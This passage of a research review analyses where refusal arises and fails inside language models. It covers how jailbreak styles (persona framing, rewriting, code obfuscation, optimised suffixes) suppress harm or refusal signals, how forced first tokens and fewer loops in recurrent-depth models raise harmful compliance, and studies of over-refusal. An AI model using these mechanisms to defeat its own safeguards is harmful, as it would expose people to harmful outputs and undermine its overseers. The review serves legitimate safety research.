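These mechanisms fit a broader pattern of suppression in late layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens are most common in the final layers of every model it studied. In models that run some of their layers repeatedly, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found these neurons mostly in the closing layers, which run once. But late layers can also strengthen a prediction. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers with a final confidence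 of at least 95%. The leading token was at most 0.3 points ahead until about 85% of the way through the model, and its lead then grew to more than 4 points within three layers.

The final layers may also treat languages differently on topics unrelated to safety. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In two 32-layer models, calibration in English improved through to the output, while in many other languages it peaked a few layers earlier. The study suggests that the final layer specialises in English. A similar tendency in Sarvam-30B could weaken refusals in Hindi or Tamil, even if no mechanism specifically targets refusal.

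### Controls for a safety-specific brake

To show that late attention opposes refusal in particular, researchers would also have to damp it on ordinary questions and measure how much other strongly predicted words gain. A similar gain would suggest that late attention tempers strong predictions in general. They would also have to compare the effect with that of damping random components at the same depth.

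A study of negation, rather than refusal, shows why the random comparison matters. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) looked for heads that lower a model's original answer when a question is negated. In Gemma 3 12B, restoring five such heads to their values on the question without negation moved the preference between the two answers by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random heads. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%, so the effect of random heads was about two-fifths as large as that of the selected heads.

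Epifantsev and colleagues found that removing the heads that promote multiple-choice letters in Llama-3.1-8B made refusal more likely. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers, which changed little. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. However, these heads promote a competing answer, so removing them may make refusal more likely only by making that answer less likely.

Apparent suppression when the whole residual stream is patched also does not establish that any one module causes it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers patched the whole stream on a task unrelated to safety and saw what looked like suppression in the deep layers. They suspected the MLPs in layers 28 to 35, but when they patched each MLP separately, none had a negative effect large enough to account for it.

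### "Okay" at the first token

Reasoning models seem to show late layers pushing against refusal more directly, because these layers visibly replace refusal words with agreeable ones. *First Token Matters* studied three models, called R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B here, that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on reasoning written by its larger model R1. They answer many harmful requests that comparable instruction-tuned models refuse.

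The researchers measured refusal with vectors taken from the instruction-tuned models. To get these vectors, they removed 200 attention heads that matter for refusal, recorded how the residual stream changed at each layer, and reversed that change. Steering along these vectors also changed the reasoning models' behaviour. On one set of harmful requests, R1-8B gave harmful answers 45% of the time without steering, 21% when steered towards refusal, and 75% when steered away from it.

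On harmful requests, the refusal signal in the reasoning models stayed fairly close to that of their counterparts while the models processed the prompt, then dropped at the first generated token. At that token, the gap between the paired models widened by 189% of the average size of the readings for R1-8B, 100% for R1-14B and only 20% for R1-7B.

Each reading is an average over all layers, so the readings show where in the text the drop occurs but not in which layers. The comparison is also uneven because, at this token, an instruction-tuned model is starting its refusal while a reasoning model is starting its reasoning. Even a reasoning model that goes on to refuse is unlikely to write "Sorry" before its visible answer begins.

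The evidence about depth is that the probabilities of "Okay" and "Alright" rise in the late layers, reaching 0.55 and 0.45 at the final layer, whether or not the model later refuses. R1-8B's refusal signal also dropped noticeably on harmless requests, though R1-7B's did not. A habit of starting the reasoning with "Okay" explains these results more simply than suppression of safety does.

An analysis of which prompt words produced "Okay" supports this reading. In the reasoning models, the strongest structural word or symbol, such as "Write" or a line break, had about 3.3 times the influence of the strongest harmful word when the model later refused, and 3.5 times when it didn't. The similar ratios suggest that the model opens with "Okay" mostly because the prompt tells it to produce something.

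A formatting habit can still affect safety, because the model continues from what it has already written. The researchers tested this by forcing the models' reasoning to start with a safety-related word or sentence, or by adding the refusal vectors only at the first generated token. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models then answered.

| Change at the start of the reasoning | R1-7B | R1-8B |
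|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal vectors added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

Starting with the single word "Safety" prevented most of the harmful answers, and a full sentence worked no better. But "Safety" both removes "Okay" and introduces the subject of safety. The experiment didn't test a neutral first word, which would have separated the two effects. The full sentence also raised errors on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 5.2% to 22.4% in R1-8B and from 13.2% to 38.0% in R1-7B, so it made the models more cautious in general.

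The researchers also trained an artificial token to place at the start of the reasoning, which reduced harmful answers to 4.8% in R1-7B and 2.2% in R1-8B. A token trained in the same way but placed before the user's request made the models answer more harmful requests than they did without it. The start of the reasoning is therefore an effective place to intervene, but this doesn't show that the model lost a refusal there, since an intervention can steer a choice the model has yet to make.

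### The outcome is readable before the reasoning

In four reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B), the late layers do not seem to erase the refusal signal at the first thinking token. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the last layer's state at that token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95, while a control that saw only the token's text performed close to chance.

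A model's last layer can therefore carry information that predicts whether it will refuse, even when its first word gives no indication. This is evidence against erasure, although Ri and colleagues studied different models from those in *First Token Matters*. Their result also does not prove that the outcome is already fixed, because the probe may be detecting kinds of requests that the model usually ends up refusing.

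Researchers tested how much the final answer could still change by cutting the reasoning off at various points and sampling eight answers from each. If a fraction $q$ of those answers are refusals, the score $4q(1-q)$ is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average score was already below 0.2, compared with 0.875 if each answer were decided by a coin flip. Switching reasoning on or off changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. In these models, most outcomes seem to be settled early in the text, leaving little for later reasoning to change.

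The separation between responses that would end in refusal and those that would end in an answer was large at the first thinking token, smaller through the middle of the reasoning and large again at the end. Someone who compared only the beginning and the middle could mistake this dip for lost safety information. Before the reasoning starts, the signal is weak for most of the prompt and rises sharply near the prompt's end.

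### A fall at the end of the reasoning

The best evidence that some models lose a refusal comes from the end of their reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise refusals and applied it to each token as reasoning models handled harmful requests. In models with poor safety, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off near that of safer models, and then collapsed over the last few tokens before the answer, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. The drop was larger in deeper layers. In two safer models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose.

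This fits with the jump in refusal writing that Weng and colleagues saw at the start of the answer, because all six of their models came from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. A well-aligned model may turn its recognition of harm into a refusal at the boundary where a poorly aligned one fails to.

The probe is a weak point because it could score well by recognising harmful subject matter instead of refusal. Yin and colleagues trained it on 256 examples, with refusals drawn from harmful requests and non-refusals from ordinary chat. A high score during the reasoning might then mean only that the model was producing text about something dangerous, and the fall might mean that it had reached a template with no such content. They also fitted the probe to the last layer. A probe usually works less well on layers it wasn't fitted to, which could make the drop look smaller in those layers.

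Yin and colleagues' causal test is more persuasive. They passed each attention head's update through the probe separately and found a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the refusal score. Disabling about 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10% on two sets of harmful prompts, from 31% for R1-7B and 32% for R1-8B on one set, and from 38% and 19% on the other. They kept the length of the output stable, which addresses the normalisation problem.

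The experiment measured refusal scores and harmful answers, both on harmful prompts. Without refusal rates on harmless prompts, we can't tell whether disabling the heads restored a judgement about harm or made the models refuse more of everything. A comparison with disabling random heads would also help, since disabling many heads can make a model write incoherent text, which is rarely harmful.

When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. The heads may therefore be carrying forward a shift towards answering that had already developed over many tokens of reasoning. In that case, the conflict would be more between earlier and later text than between early and late layers.

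### The opposite error

Over-refusal, where a model refuses requests it should answer, counts against any general claim that late layers suppress refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 and increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The late layers seem to lose the information that should have led the model to answer the harmless requests.

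The evidence for this overlap comes from two-dimensional plots made with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The groups could still be separable in a direction the plots leave out, so a probe at each layer would be a better test. Some overlap is also expected if the model is about to write the same refusal to both kinds of request, because its late layers should then contain similar states whether or not those layers caused the mistake.

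The researchers also trained the model to answer more of these harmless requests, changing only one block of layers at a time. The table gives the share of harmless requests the model answered in two tests.

| Layers trained | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 80% |
| 1–11 | 62% | 83% |
| 12–22 | 77% | 95% |
| 23–32 | 56% | 81% |
| All | 77% | 96% |

Training the middle layers reduced over-refusal about as much as training the whole model, while training the late layers helped least. Safety on harmful requests was similar in all the trained versions. If late layers were the main cause of over-refusal, changing them should have helped more. It seems to matter more whether the middle layers pass on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the later layers can use. Weng and colleagues found a compatible pattern in other models. Harmless requests that the model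 refused had stronger harm signals in attention than those it answered, and the MLPs usually wrote more refusal signal for them. The mistaken refusals therefore began when the model mistook harmless requests for harmful ones, and the late layers turned that error into a refusal.

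## What jailbreaks change, layer by layer

If a model still represents a jailbreak prompt as harmful partway through its layers, something after that point must explain why it doesn't refuse. Jailbreaks are therefore a natural place to look for late layers that suppress safety, and the first studies to do so seemed to find such layers.

### Harm seen early and lost late

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on each layer's state at the last token to sort prompts into ordinary requests, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before the first layer, the classifiers did no better than chance because every prompt ended in the same formatting token. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a linear classifier reached 85% accuracy after one layer and 99% by layer 5.

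Zhou and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the middle layers. For plain harmful requests, chat models tended to produce negative words around layers 16 to 24, which the last layers turned into the opening of a refusal. For jailbreaks, the same layers produced a mixture of negative and positive words, or words such as "Sure" and "Step". They concluded that the early layers still recognize a jailbreak as harmful, but that the jailbreak breaks the link between this recognition and the middle layers.

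The classifiers show that jailbreaks differ from other prompts, but not that the model recognises them as harmful. Many jailbreaks have a long wrapper or a string of odd characters, so a classifier could pick them out by format alone. A better test would be to train the classifier on plain harmful and harmless requests, then check whether it labels jailbreaks as harmful.

The researchers tested the broken link by imitating it. While a model processed a plain harmful request, they replaced its layer 23 state at the last token with the state from a harmless request, but only for the first word of the reply. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of requests each one answered.

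| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Plain harmful requests after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.2% | 0.7% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 38.7% | 73.0% | 81.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.4% | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.6% | 48.2% | 72.9% |

In four of the five models, the swap worked better than the jailbreaks did. The swap discards everything the earlier layers computed at that position, so it shows that a harmful answer can start from a harmless state at layer 23. It does not show that jailbreaks create such a state. The swap rarely worked in Llama-2-7B-Chat, perhaps because later layers and later tokens could still attend to the words of the request.

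Zhou and colleagues also saw that when a jailbreak only slightly disturbed the middle layers of a safer model, refusal words became the most likely again in the later layers.

Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, came closer to the better test. They started from 5,082 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of the chat model Vicuna. At each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 and Vicuna, they trained classifiers to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model had refused, then tested them on jailbreaks that the model had answered. In both models, the classifiers flagged more than 80% of the jailbreaks as harmful up to layer 12, but did worse in deeper layers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks resemble harmful prompts in the early layers and become more like harmless ones in later layers, and they built an early-exit defence on that result.

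### Why a successful jailbreak has to look harmless at the end

The decline in the late layers would have appeared whatever made the jailbreaks succeed. The last layer's state determines the first word of the reply, and the model had answered every jailbreak in the test, so that state must have favoured answering. The model had also refused all of the harmful training examples. A classifier trained on the last layers can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests by whether the model is about to refuse, and if it does, it will label a successful jailbreak harmless almost by definition.

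An invented example shows how this can happen without any loss of the harm signal. One of the two kinds of classifier in the study assigns a prompt to the group whose average is nearer. Suppose that along one direction at layer 10, harmless prompts average 0, refused harmful prompts average 3 and a jailbreak sits at 2. The classifier assigns the jailbreak to the harmful group. By layer 30, the model has added a refusal signal to the refused prompts, which moves their average to 20. The jailbreak is still at 2, but the classifier now assigns it to the harmless group because the harmful average has moved away.

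Late writing predicts this, but a plot of the classifier's accuracy would look the same if a late layer had erased the signal. Comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones of the same type would help, since both have the same wrapper. The early-layer result of 80% also means little without the false-alarm rate on harmless requests in the same wrappers, because a classifier that flagged any long or unusual prompt would catch most jailbreaks.

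### A fall after layer 66

The most specific claim that late layers lose a jailbreak's harm signal comes from a blog post by a student researcher. Hoffend (2025) examined Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, with 300 sets of three prompts. Each set has a base prompt, a variant meant to be more harmful and a paraphrase of the base. The score at layer $\ell$ is

$$S_\ell = d_\ell(\text{base}, \text{variant}) - d_\ell(\text{base}, \text{paraphrase})$$

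where $d_\ell$ is the cosine distance between two states, or 1 minus their cosine. Subtracting the second distance is meant to remove differences that come only from rewording.

For ordinary harmful topics such as weapons and fraud, the score rose through nearly the whole network, peaked at layers 75 to 77, and fell 6% to 13% by the output. For the 60 jailbreak sets, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell 51%. Hoffend suggests that the model may detect the attack and that something in the late layers may override the detection, but also lists other explanations and says the data are not enough to choose between them.

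A sample jailbreak set from the post shows a more basic problem. The base prompt is a question about how to break into a car, and the variant is the same question with a fake system instruction in front. Since the request is the same in both, the score measures the effect of the added instruction rather than the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. A fall in the later layers then means that the model's representations of the two prompts became more similar, as we would expect if it were about to refuse both. Hoffend gives no attack success rate, so the 51% fall could come from jailbreaks that failed.

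The other topics do compare harmless requests with harmful ones, which makes the contrast between 51% and 6% to 13% hard to interpret. Hoffend also notes that there was no control with harmless requests in jailbreak format. If a request for a bread recipe after a fake system instruction produced the same curve, the harmfulness of the requests would not explain the fall.

The score can fall even when the variant has not moved any closer to the base. For example, if the two distances are 0.40 and 0.10 at one layer and 0.40 and 0.25 at a later one, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Dilution could also account for part of the fall, as noted earlier.

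Only one of the 300 sets met the post's threshold for suppression. That does not refute the claim, because the threshold compares the average score in layers 0 to 20 with the average after layer 50. A peak at layer 66 and the fall after it both occur after layer 50, so the comparison cannot detect them.

### Persona, rewriting and code

Unlike these studies, which treat jailbreaks as one kind of thing, Chua and colleagues compared three types of attack using the harmfulness and refusal directions introduced earlier. Persona framing asks the model to play a character without the usual rules, rewriting rephrases the request to sound acceptable, and code obfuscation hides the request inside a programming task. They measured only jailbreaks that had succeeded. The table shows the readings at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

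| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | present | present |
| Persona framing | present | suppressed |
| Rewriting | below zero | present |
| Code obfuscation | near zero | suppressed |

They also traced the signals through all the layers. The harm signal for persona prompts was active from layer 12 to layer 28, as it was for plain harmful requests. For rewritten requests it was below zero in nearly every layer, and for code it stayed near zero throughout. No type of attack showed a harm signal that rose early and then disappeared sooner than it does for plain requests, which we would expect from at least one of them if late layers were erasing recognition. Persona framing looks like non-use, since the harm signal persists without a refusal, while rewriting and code seem to prevent the signal from forming.

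The result for rewriting is the least certain. Chua and colleagues computed the harm direction from bluntly worded harmful requests in AdvBench and harmless prompts from ordinary conversations in UltraChat, so the direction probably reflects tone and length as well as harm. A rewritten request may score below zero because it reads like a conversation. The score was already strongly negative in layers 0 to 4, which is suspicious because those layers have done little processing.

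The paper is also inconsistent here. It says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but rewriting activated it. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, it describes the harm signal of rewritten requests as moderate to high in one place and negative in another.

### Recognition and refusal writing under four attacks

Weng and colleagues summarised each prompt with two scores, both read just before the answer. The perception score $P$ comes from probes on the attention updates. Let $s_\ell$ be the output of the harm probe at layer $\ell$ before it is squeezed into a probability, and let $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ be the mean and standard deviation of that output on the training prompts. The decision score $D$ averages refusal writing by the MLPs:

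$$P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal L_P|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L_P}\frac{s_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal L_D|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L_D}\mathrm{RWS}^M_\ell$$

The sets $\mathcal L_P$ and $\mathcal L_D$ contain the layers selected for each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the perception layers are 11 to 13. Ordinary requests score low on both measures and plain harmful requests score high on both, which gives two reference points for comparing other requests.

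In three models, the attack that disguises a request as a task, such as completing code or editing text, had the lowest perception scores, fairly low decision scores and the highest success rate. Two other attacks, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that optimises a readable prompt, had higher perception scores but still led to little refusal writing, and they often succeeded. An attack that adds an optimised string of characters left refusal writing close to its level for plain harmful requests and succeeded less often.

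Attacks can prevent a refusal at either stage. The disguised task fits Chua and colleagues' result for code obfuscation, in which the model barely detects the harm while it reads the prompt. The rewriting and readable-prompt attacks look more like cases where the model detects the harm but does not refuse. These scores are averages over groups of prompts, so they do not show whether the jailbreaks that succeeded within a group scored lower than those that failed.

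In over-refusal, by contrast, a model can refuse a harmless request on a weak harm signal. The harm signals that accompany over-refusal, described earlier, were still much weaker in XSTest than those of plain harmful requests. Some rewritten requests keep part of their harm signal and still get an answer, so no single harm-signal threshold would separate refusals from answers.

### The disagreement about rewriting

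Both studies tested the rewriting method PAIR and reached nearly opposite conclusions, though they measured different things. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR removes the harm signal and leaves the refusal signal in place, while Weng and colleagues found that it leaves part of the harm signal and produces weak refusal writing.

| | Chua and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers read for harm in Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 11 to 13 |
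| Position read for harm | last token of the request | just before the answer |
| Harm measure | direction in the whole residual stream | probes on attention updates |
| Examples used to fit it | blunt harmful requests and ordinary conversations | harmful and harmless requests with similar wording |
| Refusal measure | direction in the residual stream | increase in refusal words from the MLPs |
| Jailbreaks included | successful ones | whole attack groups |

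The difference in layers does not fully explain the results, because Chua and colleagues found a negative harm signal for rewriting in nearly every layer, including the layers Weng and colleagues used.

Token position is a more promising explanation. A rewritten request can be long and may end with a harmless sentence about tone or format. The last token of the request may then carry little sign of harm, while attention at the formatting tokens can still pick up signs of harm from earlier words. The examples used to fit the probes may matter as much. Weng and colleagues used pairs with closely matched sentence structure, so their probes were less likely to treat polite, conversational text as harmless.

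The two sets of refusal readings may not conflict. A refusal direction can be present in the residual stream even if the MLPs barely raise the score of "Sorry". The rewritten requests got answers, so whatever refusal signal Chua and colleagues detected was evidently too weak, or the later modules did not respond to it. Running both harm measures on the same prompts at both positions would settle most of this.

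Some effects may be common to many attacks even if the balance between them varies. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues report that, across seven attacks on five models, jailbreaks generally move internal states towards those of safe prompts, weaken components that promote refusal and strengthen those that promote agreement. They also report a strong correlation between the shift in the states and the change in the components. Part of that correlation may come from their method, because both measurements depend on the direction that separates safe from harmful prompts. They use this direction to choose one refusal token and one agreement token, then score each component by how much it favours the refusal token over the agreement token.

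### A few changes that bring the refusal back

All these comparisons show what differs in a jailbreak without testing which differences make it work. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse a jailbreak it would otherwise answer. For each jailbreak, they ran the plain version of the request, which the model refuses. They used sparse autoencoders to define features, then copied these from the plain run into the jailbreak run, one feature at a single token each time.

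Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated the effect of each change. Let $\mathrm{KL}$ measure how far the model's prediction for the first word of its reply is from its prediction on the plain request. For token $i$ and a feature with direction $v$, the estimated change is

$$\Delta \approx \big(\nabla_{h_i}\mathrm{KL}\cdot v\big)\,\big((h_i^{\text{plain}}-h_i^{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot v\big)$$

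The first factor is how sensitive the prediction is to the feature, and the second is how far the feature would move. The method makes the change with the most negative estimate, recalculates and repeats.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight changes in an early layer were enough to restore the refusal, and at layer 7 the method succeeded on every jailbreak tested. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine changes, and they worked reliably only from around layer 36 onward.

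The layers after each change ran as normal, and they produced a refusal once an earlier layer supplied the missing signals. This is good evidence that the late layers could still produce a refusal. It fits better with a weak or missing input than with late layers that erase whatever refusal signal reaches them. It does not rule out some suppression in those layers, since a stronger signal might overcome it.

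Kumar and Ahuja counted a reply as a refusal when its first word matched the first word of the plain refusal. That word is often "I", which can also begin a compliant reply, although they checked some full replies from Llama. They do not report whether similar changes would make the model refuse harmless requests in the same wrapper. The search also picks from thousands of features at every token, so it may find changes that restore refusal without identifying why the jailbreak succeeded.

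At layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B, the method mostly changed features at the words of the request. By layer 15, it had shifted towards the formatting tokens and the request's punctuation. This matches the earlier evidence that the signal moves across token positions as a refusal forms, and it means that a jailbreak can leave signs of harm detectable at one token but not at another.

In one persona attack, two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. The first strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a formatting token, and the second weakened a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark. Chua and colleagues had found that persona framing keeps the harm signal at the end of the request, so in such attacks the signal may not reach the formatting tokens at full strength. At layer 3, restoring the refusal took five changes, most of which weakened features linked to ordinary text.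 The last one strengthened a feature for harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja could not explain why that helped.

### After the answer begins

A jailbreak can succeed at the prompt and still fail a few words into the answer. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked this through the answer using only the model's output scores. At each token, they took the average score of a list of compliance words and subtracted the average score of a list of refusal words. They tested four models (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) with three attacks: an optimised suffix, a fictional template and a conversation that builds up context over several turns.

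The average difference over the first five tokens distinguished successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.77. In 40.0% of the failures, the output first leaned towards compliance and then turned to refusal over the rest of the answer, compared with 7.7% of the successes. Compliance words stayed ahead on average in the other 92.3% of successes, so the output of a successful jailbreak rarely shifts to refusal and then back to compliance. The word lists are crude, though, since compliance words also stayed ahead in about half of the failures. These measurements also cover only the final output, so refusal may have led at some middle layer and disappeared before then.

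Park and colleagues included the control that Hoffend lacked, harmless requests in the same attack format. They used it to place each attack on a scale,

$$\mathrm{RP} = \frac{M_{\text{success}}-M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}}-M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where each $M$ is the average difference between compliance and refusal words for a group of prompts. A value of 0 means that successful jailbreaks look like the average harmful request in that format, and a value of 1 means that they look like harmless ones. The table gives the results for the optimised suffix.

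| Model | Attack success rate | RP before the answer | RP during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8.3% | 1.01 | 3.80 |
| Gemma | 33.3% | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Mistral | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 76.7% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The same attack seems to work quite differently in different models, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. The harmful group includes the successful jailbreaks, so if $a$ is the success rate,

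$$M_{\text{success}}-M_{\text{harmful}} = (1-a)\,(M_{\text{success}}-M_{\text{failed}})$$

Attacks on Qwen succeed 76.7% of the time, so its values retain less than a quarter of the gap between successes and failures, which pushes them towards zero. Llama's 3.80 has a different weakness because it comes from only five successful attacks out of 60.

The fictional template allows a more informative comparison because it succeeded at similar rates on both models, 55.0% on Llama and 58.3% on Qwen. During the answer, however, Llama scored 0.84 and Qwen 0.31. The distance between the models, combining the readings before and during the answer, was 0.57, with a wide 95% interval of 0.24 to 1.03. A layer-by-layer result for one attack on one model may therefore not hold for another model, even when the attack works equally often on both.

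How strongly the harm signal returns during the answer also depends on the type of attack. Chua and colleagues measured this with new harm and refusal directions computed from the first 32 tokens of answers. For persona framing and rewriting, both signals came back strongly, but too late to redirect the answer. For code obfuscation, the harm signal was moderate, and the refusal signal was negative in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They took each reading at the peak token for that type of attack, which makes a recovery easier to find.

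The harm signal may return because the model detects harm in its own answer that it never detected in the request. Once the model has written part of a harmful answer, later tokens can attend to that plainly worded text, however the prompt disguised the request. The signal's return therefore doesn't imply that it was present but hidden earlier.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a case of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The attack hid a dangerous word in a spelling puzzle. The model assembled the word from its parts and did not represent the word's meaning until after writing it out, so while the model read the prompt, there was no recognition for the late layers to suppress. The model then began to answer, and a tendency to complete the sentence grammatically delayed the refusal until the next sentence.

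## What happens when later layers are skipped

Skipping late layers should make a model refuse more often if those layers suppress refusals, and less often if they produce them. Skipping layers also makes a model less capable, and a model that writes only nonsense gives few harmful answers without being any safer. Researchers therefore have to measure refusals, harmful answers and general ability together.

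### Taking the first word from an earlier layer

In an early version of this test, the safeguards seemed to be in late layers. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) rewrote 100 harmful requests to sound less blatant and gave them to Llama 2 13B Chat, which has 40 layers. They took the first token of each reply from an intermediate layer, as the logit lens does, and let the full model write the rest. They concluded that harmful information persists in early layers and that later layers activate the safeguards.

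Taking the first token from any single layer had little effect. The model normally responded to 39% of the requests, and to 40% when the first token came from layer 25, the most effective layer. The figure reaches 55% only by counting every request that got a response with at least one of the tested layers above layer 13. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested every other layer, so each request had up to 13 chances to get a response. Some of the increase would probably appear even if no layer contained a safeguard, because different first tokens lead to different replies.

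A second experiment used only requests that the models had refused and took the first token from layers 1 to 5. Human raters judged more of the new answers harmful, especially those from Vicuna 13B, and more uninformative. The number of harmful answers could only rise, because the models had originally refused every request. Lens readings from such early layers are also mostly noise, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can abandon a refusal when its first token is replaced. This result is about token position, and it fits the argument by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

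### Running fewer loops

Recurrent-depth models allow a cleaner test. They pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times, and each pass is called a loop. If $f$ is the shared block, $x$ the input and $h_k$ the stream after $k$ loops, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

Whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops. Running fewer saves computation and changes no weights.

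*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* covers the Ouro family, trained with four loops, and Huginn-0125, trained with an average of 32. Ouro comes in two sizes, each with a "Thinking" version that had extra reasoning training. The researchers tested the models on 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests, and a separate model judged the answers. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that got real help. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

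| Model | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| | 2 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 |
| | 4 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 |
| | 2 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 |
| | 4 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.517 |
| | 2 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 0.783 |
| | 4 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.800 |

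With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 89% of its maths accuracy, but its harmful compliance rises from 0.038 to 0.205. Someone who cut the loops to save money and tested only maths would miss the rise in harmful compliance. The larger Thinking model changes little until it is cut to a single loop.

A failure to recognise harm does not explain the missing refusals. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. One loop is a pass through the whole block of layers, so a high AUC at that point is stronger evidence of recognition than a high AUC at the first layer of an ordinary model. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, had reported that more loops made the models safer on 330 harmful prompts. Based on a principal component plot, it attributed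 the improvement to a growing ability to tell harmful from harmless prompts. The probe results make that explanation less likely.

The claim that refusal fades faster than ability has weaker support. After one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking keeps 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy. The other two models in the table also keep less of their refusal gap than of their maths accuracy, but the confidence intervals for the difference include zero.

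### Harmful answers or broken text

Models often repeat themselves when they run few loops, and a judge can mistake repetitive text on a dangerous topic for real help. The researchers therefore discarded an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. All the safety figures in the table use only the remaining answers.

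The filter kept 99% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's answers to harmful requests at two loops but only 38% at one, so the one-loop harmful compliance rate of 0.622 is based on a minority of its answers. The one-loop result for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is more reliable because 96% of its answers passed the filter. With a larger judge, that model's one-loop compliance was 0.204 instead of 0.344, still about ten times the same judge's figure for four loops.

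The researchers also ran a check that didn't use generated text, comparing the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a fixed refusal. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the compliant sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful requests with four loops and 77% with one, while its results on harmless requests barely changed. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such shift, so the evidence for that model comes from its written answers.

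### What the missing loops add

The researchers computed a refusal direction after each loop from the difference between refused and answered prompts. The cosine similarity between the one-loop and four-loop directions was 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose direction changed least, also kept the most refusal behaviour at one loop, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

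Removing the direction at full depth cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%, and its refusal gap from 0.80 to 0.08. Refusals fell much less in the other models, from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so those two must have other ways to produce a refusal.

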